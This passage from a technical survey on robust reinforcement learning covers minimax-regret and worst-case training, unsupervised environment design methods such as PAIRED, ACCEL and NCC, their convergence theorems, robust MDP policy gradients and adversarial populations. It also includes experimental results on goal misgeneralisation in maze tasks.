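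Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that this kind of stagnation happens in practice. They propose a stricter objective for choosing a minimax-regret policy that also acts well in the remaining environments. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, produces such a policy if it converges, and in their experiments it kept learning after ordinary regret training had stagnated. Training on worst-case return can stagnate in the same way, because once the agent does as well as it can in the hardest environment, improving elsewhere doesn't change its score.

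### When informative environments are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives evidence for using regret when training rarely includes the environments that matter most. In one task, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that always goes to the corner does well in training but fails if the cheese is elsewhere in deployment. This failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy still navigates competently but pursues the wrong goal.

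Here the policy can see the whole maze, so the best policy is the same under any weights that include every maze. The weights still matter, because training only finds a policy that is approximately best. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If going to the corner is wrong in 0.1% of training mazes, a policy that always goes there lowers the average return by at most 0.001, so training could stop at that policy. If 90% of the mazes in deployment have the cheese elsewhere, and the mistake lowers the return by 0.8 in each, the policy's average return there is 0.72 lower than it could be.

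A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum can't fail like this. Because the policy sees the maze, the minimum worst-case regret is zero, so the policy's regret is at most 0.01 in every maze and therefore under every distribution of mazes. If the policy couldn't see everything relevant, the bound would have to include the regret that no policy can avoid.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of informative mazes, where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10% of training. They then tested the policies on informative mazes. Ordinary domain randomisation needed the following shares to learn the intended goal:

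| Task | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | about 10% |

The regret-based methods trained more often on mazes where the estimated regret was high. In the corner task, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of the mazes were informative. ACCEL, the most flexible method, also generates new mazes by making small changes to high-regret ones. When it used the exact best return for each maze, it was highly robust in all three tasks, even at the smallest nonzero share of informative mazes.

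That version relied on an algorithm that solves each maze, and a designer wouldn't usually have one. A more realistic version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze so far. In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The informative mazes have few chests, so the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, and the estimated regret stays too low for ACCEL to select those mazes for more training.

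No method could increase the share of informative mazes if it never encountered one. When the original distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could create them. The approach also relies on the reward being correct in these rare cases, which a designer who didn't anticipate them may not have checked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that optimising worst-case return can also allow goal misgeneralisation when some mazes have a low best achievable return, because the worst case may then be a maze that offers little reward instead of one that reveals that the policy has learned the wrong goal.

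## Does training with adversarially chosen weights converge?

To train for the worst case, a designer can let the weights respond to the policy. One player improves the policy for the current weights, and the other moves weight towards the environments where that policy does badly. The two updates repeat in the hope of solving

max_π min_w Σ_m w_m J_m(π).

For worst-case regret, the second player looks for high regret instead of low return.

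The two players can cycle without converging. Suppose training starts with policy A, which earns 10 in E1 and 0 in E2. The second player puts all the weight on E2, so training switches to B, the best policy there. B earns 0 in E1, so the second player moves the weight to E1, where A is the best policy, and the cycle repeats. Policy C has the highest worst-case return of the three, but training never reaches it because it isn't the best policy in either environment alone.

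### Why averaging works for a short list of policies

Averaging the policies in this cycle guarantees a return of only 4, because choosing A or B with equal probability earns 5 in E1 and 4 in E2. C alone guarantees 5. The weights also have to respond to all the policies so far, not just the latest one. One way is to multiply each environment's weight by exp(−η × return) after every round, for a small η, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The policy player then picks the best policy for the new weights.

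When the weight on E1 is above 1/3 but below 5/9, that policy is C. C earns 1 more in E1 than in E2, so each round with C multiplies the odds of E1 by e^(−η). Once the weight falls below 1/3, the best policy is B, which earns 8 more in E2 than in E1, so one round with B multiplies the odds by e^(8η). The policies therefore settle into about eight rounds of C for each round of B. Drawing one of the past policies at random gives C with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9, which is the mixture with the best worst-case return, 16/3.

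The general argument has two parts. Let V be the best return that any mixture of policies can guarantee. The policy in each round is the best one for that round's weights, so its weighted return is at least V. The exponential update also keeps the average of these weighted returns within B√(ln M/(2T)) of the lowest average return in any single environment. Here M is the number of environments, T is the number of rounds, and B is the range of returns. A random past policy therefore guarantees at least

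V − B√(ln M/(2T)).

With two environments and B = 10, about 3,500 rounds bring the guarantee within 0.1 of V. If each policy is only within δ of the best for its weights, the guarantee falls by another δ.

The current policy never settles in this example. The guarantee applies to the mixture of past policies, which requires the designer to draw one policy at random and keep it for the whole episode. Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't produce such a mixture. For example, a network that computes the action θ₁θ₂x outputs x when its parameters are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but averaging those parameters gives (0, 0), and the network then outputs 0 for every x. A designer could store all the past networks and draw one for each episode, but 3,500 large networks take a lot of storage.

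### Unsupervised environment design and PAIRED

In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze. An algorithm then chooses the parameters to suit the current policy. Dennis and colleagues introduced this framework together with a method called PAIRED, which trains three neural networks: the policy they want (the protagonist), a second policy (the antagonist), and an adversary that designs environments. Each round has four steps:

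1. The adversary proposes an environment.
2. Both policies run several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Updates to the adversary and the antagonist raise this estimate, while updates to the protagonist lower it.

An impossible maze adds no regret, so the adversary gains nothing from proposing one.

PAIRED's theorem assumes that the three networks have reached a Nash equilibrium, where none can improve its own score by changing alone. It also assumes that the antagonist and the adversary couldn't do better by changing together. Under these assumptions, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Without the second assumption, equilibrium implies only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which may still be poor performance if the antagonist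 is weak.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent learning may not converge. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, add that the proof treats the game as a finite table of deterministic policies. In practice, training adjusts the parameters of neural networks, and the minimax theorem doesn't hold in general for games over those parameters. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the guarantee only for policies that have reached an equilibrium.

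PAIRED nevertheless did well on new mazes. In 50 trials each, its policies succeeded in 40% of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18% at a harder one. Policies trained on worst-case return succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation solved neither maze. In a separate test with the Hopper robot, once an adversary that minimised return could apply full-strength forces, it drove the robot's reward to zero, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

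### A method with a convergence proof

Monette and colleagues replace the environment-designing network with a list of N environments and one weight for each. Their method is called NCC, for nonconvex-concave optimisation. If s_m(θ) is the policy's regret in environment m, or its negative return, the objective is

min_θ max_w f(θ, w), where f(θ, w) = Σ_m w_m s_m(θ) − α Σ_m w_m ln w_m.

The last term is α times the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are equal. It makes f strongly concave in w, meaning that f curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For any policy, there is then exactly one best set of weights:

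w_m ∝ exp(s_m/α).

For negative returns, this is the exponential reweighting from the section on hedging, with equal believed weights and β = 1/α. The entropy term therefore reintroduces a starting belief, the uniform distribution, although the aim was to avoid needing one.

Each update has four steps:

1. Draw environments according to w, run the policy in them, and estimate the gradient for θ.
2. Estimate the score s_m in every environment on the list.
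3. Move θ a very short distance downhill.
4. Move w a longer distance uphill, then project it onto the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

The projection finds the nearest point in that set. For example, it turns (0.7, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.4), and (1.2, 0.1) into (1, 0).

The different step sizes prevent the cycling. Because the weights move much faster than the policy, they stay close to the best response to it. Policy updates then approximately perform gradient descent on a single function, Φ(θ) = max_w f(θ, w). Without the entropy term, the best weights could jump from one environment to another after a tiny change in the policy, and Φ would have kinks at those points.

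Theorem 5.1 makes the following assumptions:

- The list of environments and the episodes are finite, and states and rewards are bounded.
- The policy gives every action at least some fixed probability ζ, and its action probabilities vary smoothly with θ.
- Every environment keeps at least some fixed positive weight.
- The gradient estimates come from REINFORCE or a similar unbiased estimator.

Let ℓ bound how fast the gradient of f changes, σ² the noise in its estimates, and Δ the initial distance of Φ from its optimum. The step sizes are of order α²/ℓ³ for the policy and 1/ℓ for the weights, and each sampled environment gets on the order of max{1, σ²ℓ/(αε²)} episodes. The theorem states that training then finds a policy with ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ < ε after a number of updates of order

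Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴).

The ε⁴ appears to be a misprint for ε². Multiplying all rewards, α and ε by 10 only changes the units, so it should leave both terms unchanged. It does with ε², but with ε⁴ the second term becomes 100 times smaller. With ε², training would need about 1/ε² updates of about 1/ε² episodes each, or about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total, which is the same dependence on ε as for fixed weights.

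### What the theorem promises

The result is a best-iterate guarantee, which means that at least one policy visited during training has a small gradient, but not necessarily the final one.

That policy and its best weights form an approximate first-order equilibrium, where neither player can gain much from a small step along its gradient. The weights are the best possible for that policy because f is concave in w, but the policy may be only a local optimum. For example, suppose two environments each have two rooms, X and Y, and each episode is equally likely to start in either room. In the first environment, turning left in X earns a reward of 3 and ends the episode, while turning right leads to Y. In Y, turning right earns a reward of 2, turning left earns nothing, and both end the episode. The second environment swaps the roles of X and Y.

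Always turning left earns 3 from one starting room and nothing from the other, so it averages 1.5 in both environments. Always turning right earns 2 in both. But if a policy that always turns left starts to turn right with small probabilities p in X and q in Y, its returns in the two environments change by about (2q − 3p)/2 and (2p − 3q)/2. Their sum is negative, so at least one return falls. The two environments have equal returns and therefore equal weights, so the gradient points back towards always turning left. NCC can stay at that policy, with a worst-case return of 1.5, even though always turning right would earn 2.

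The entropy term also changes the objective, so even at the global minimum of Φ, the worst-case score can be up to α ln N above the lowest possible. In the A, B and C example with α = 1, the solution chooses C with probability 0.97 instead of 8/9, which lowers the worst-case return from 5.33 to 5.10. With 4,000 environments and α = 0.032, as in one of the maze experiments, α ln N is about 0.27, which is large if returns lie between 0 and 1.

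The step sizes in the proof are also far too small to be practical. For episodes of 250 steps, returns of at most 1, a minimum action probability of 0.01, a minimum weight of 0.00001, α = 0.05 and policy smoothness constants of 1, ℓ is about 21 million. The policy's step size is then around 10⁻²⁵, ignoring a constant factor, while the maze experiments used 0.001.

### NCC in practice

Monette and colleagues dropped several of the theorem's conditions because meeting them made performance worse. They trained the policy with PPO instead of plain gradient steps, and used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. In two of the three benchmarks, they also changed the list of environments during training by sampling new ones at every update and keeping the 4,000 with the highest scores. They list α = 0 for the XLand-Minigrid benchmark, which removes the strong concavity that the proof depends on,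 and they shrank α during training for the Craftax benchmark.

The largest departure is in the score, because exact regret is rarely available and many of the experiments used learnability instead. For tasks that end in success or failure, learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. It is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to choose training levels.

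For tasks with other returns, Monette and colleagues multiply the standard deviation of an environment's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return over all environments. An environment scores highly if its returns vary and their average is neither very low nor very high.

Choosing environments by learnability gives the policy useful practice, but it can conflict with the worst-case aim. An environment where the policy always fails scores zero, even though it may matter most. The policy also isn't trained to minimise learnability, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the theorem doesn't apply.

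The baselines were domain randomisation, Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which stores high-scoring environments and returns to them, and Sampling For Learnability (SFL). *DiscoGen* (2026) describes SFL as two stages: run the policy in a large batch of random environments to score them, then train on a mixture of the high-scoring ones and random ones. Each method had ten runs per benchmark. Monette and colleagues show the scores only as charts, but they list the mean time per run:

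| Benchmark | Result for NCC | NCC | SFL | PLR | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, mazes with 60 walls | Higher solve rate; large lead on the hardest solvable mazes when it used regret | 1 h 2 min | 28 min | 45 min | 43 min |
| XLand-Minigrid, varied gridworld tasks | Much higher solve rate, but only with learnability | 3 h 32 min | 9 h 17 min | 2 h 48 min | 2 h 42 min |
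| Craftax, a survival game | Better than PLR; about equal to SFL with the new learnability score | 5 h 35 min | 4 h 29 min | 3 h 25 min | 3 h 28 min |

The times are for NCC with regret on Minigrid and NCC with learnability elsewhere. On Minigrid, NCC ran on a different type of GPU from the baselines, so those times aren't directly comparable.

The Minigrid result with regret is the closest to the theory, because regret keeps the game zero-sum and an exact solver supplied the best returns. NCC and SFL performed equally on Craftax, which suggests that the gain there came from the new score rather than from learning the weights by gradient steps.

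Later work has focused more on finding better scores than on proving stronger convergence theorems. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one training update in an environment changes the policy's parameters, and scores the environment by the squared size of that change divided by the step size. For a small gradient step, this approximates the improvement in return. On 12 hand-designed mazes, PACE's interquartile mean solve rate (the mean of the middle half of results) was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for PLR. On Craftax, PACE scored 0.694 and the best baseline scored 0.618, but their confidence intervals overlapped widely. The experiments didn't include NCC. PACE may give too little weight to environments where the policy never earns a reward, because the policy learns little from an update there.

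### Policy gradients for robust MDPs

Global convergence guarantees exist for robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty sets, where the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) uses two nested loops. The inner loop searches for the worst transition probabilities for the current policy, to within a tolerance. The outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy against those probabilities. After each step, the tolerance shrinks to at most the discount factor times its previous value, which saves computation early on and prevents errors in the inner loop from causing oscillations later.

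If the policy is a table with an entry for every state and action, and episodes can start in any state, the outer loop gets within ε of the best worst-case value in about 1/ε⁴ steps. The proof shows that a smoothed version of the worst-case objective has a form of gradient dominance. For convex rectangular sets, the inner loop also reaches its global optimum, in about 1/ε² steps. On random test problems, the error relative to an exact method fell to zero, as the theorem predicts. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the global guarantee to softmax policies, which calculate action probabilities from unrestricted numbers.

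Wang, Ho and Petrik also state that the outer loop finds the best policy for non-rectangular sets, as long as the inner problem can be solved accurately. The example with rooms X and Y contradicts this. The inner problem only requires comparing two returns, but gradient steps that start from always turning left go back and forth near that policy and never reach the better one. Differences in reward functions aren't the cause, because the environments can share one function that assigns the rewards to the final states. With a rectangular set, the adversary can reduce the return from turning left to zero in both rooms. Turning right more often then improves the worst case, so the gradient steps don't get stuck.

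Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, criticise the same proof for implicitly assuming that each policy has only finitely many worst-case environments. They also point out that finding the worst case, even for a fixed policy, is strongly NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets. One of their algorithms finds it by a random search that reaches the global optimum but is inefficient. A faster algorithm leaves an error that grows the further the set is from being rectangular.

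Their actor-critic method is supposed to find a policy within ε of the best in about 1/ε⁴ iterations for non-rectangular sets. This must require some further condition, because even when the set is convex, a policy can be worse than the best although no small change improves it. Suppose the adversary can mix the two environments' transition probabilities in any proportion, as long as it uses the same proportion throughout. The set is then convex, but always turning left is still worth 1.5 and always turning right 2, and every small change from always turning left still lowers the worst-case return.

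### Larger families and global optima

NCC's theorem covers a finite list of environments, but a simulator's parameters are usually continuous. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) argues that a finite grid can represent a continuous family if small changes in the parameters hardly affect performance. But a grid with ten values for each of six parameters has a million points, and NCC would have to score the policy at all of them in every update.

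Sampling environments is another option. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) bounds the probability that a new sample would invalidate an approximate stationary point found on a finite sample. The bound holds for any algorithm that finds the point, but it doesn't guarantee that the point is a good solution.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) gives a method that converges to a global optimum. The learner doesn't know the several sets of transition probabilities but can sample from them, and the adversary chooses among combinations of them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about 1/ε² samples are enough to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible, regardless of the number of states. The guarantee requires the adversary's set of choices to be rectangular by state, meaning that the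 adversary can choose a combination for each state independently.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows goals other than total reward. Its gradient method for general policies approaches a stationary point. The paper gives a global guarantee only for tabular problems with a known model, where its method optimises how often the policy visits each state and action instead of the policy's parameters. In one fixed environment, the return is linear in these visit frequencies. With several environments, the same policy produces different visit frequencies in each, and the constraint that they all come from one policy is generally non-convex.

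For long-run average reward, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) instead converts any learning algorithm with sublinear regret into an optimal robust policy. Such an algorithm can use its early experience to adapt to the environment. The reward it loses while adapting has no effect on a long-run average, though it does lower the average over a short episode.

More general theorems on two-player optimisation depend on gradient dominance. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) summarises earlier results showing that training can reach a stationary point if this condition holds for one player, and a min-max solution if it holds for both. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a condition of this type for all n players. In NCC, the weights cause no difficulty, but averaging over environments can break gradient dominance for the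 policy.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves convergence for sufficiently wide neural networks if the game is convex-concave in the networks' outputs. Returns over several steps usually don't have this form, because they depend on products of the probabilities of successive actions.

### Populations of adversaries

A single adversary can be too predictable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east in a wind from the north or south. If one adversary always sends wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. The paper's method, RAP, trains several adversaries from different random starting points and draws one for each episode. Each adversary adds small disturbances to the robot's actions and learns only from its own episodes.

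In the A, B and C example, one adversary in E1 and another in E2 would weight the two environments equally, making C the best policy. But C earns less in E2, so the adversary in E1 would gain by moving to E2, and the cycle could start again. RAP has no term that keeps the adversaries different and relies on random starting points and noisy gradients instead.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the policies on three simulated robots with altered friction in different parts of the body. The mean returns over ten training runs were:

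| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against three adversaries beat training against one by 75% on Hopper and 7% on Half-Cheetah, but by only 2% on Ant. Domain randomisation did best on two of the robots, helped by its designers choosing which masses and frictions to vary. On Half-Cheetah, its policy learned to do well at low friction at the expense of the rest of the range. When Vinitsky and colleagues trained and tested it on friction values from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

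The paper also tested Hopper policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, so a high return at the end of training didn't show that a policy would do well in the worst case. Policies trained with three adversaries were robust to most adversaries from other runs. The paper offers no theory for why a population helps, but suggests that it may approximate the mixed strategy that a single adversary can't represent. Hopper's test return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined as more were added, perhaps because each adversary had fewer episodes to learn from.
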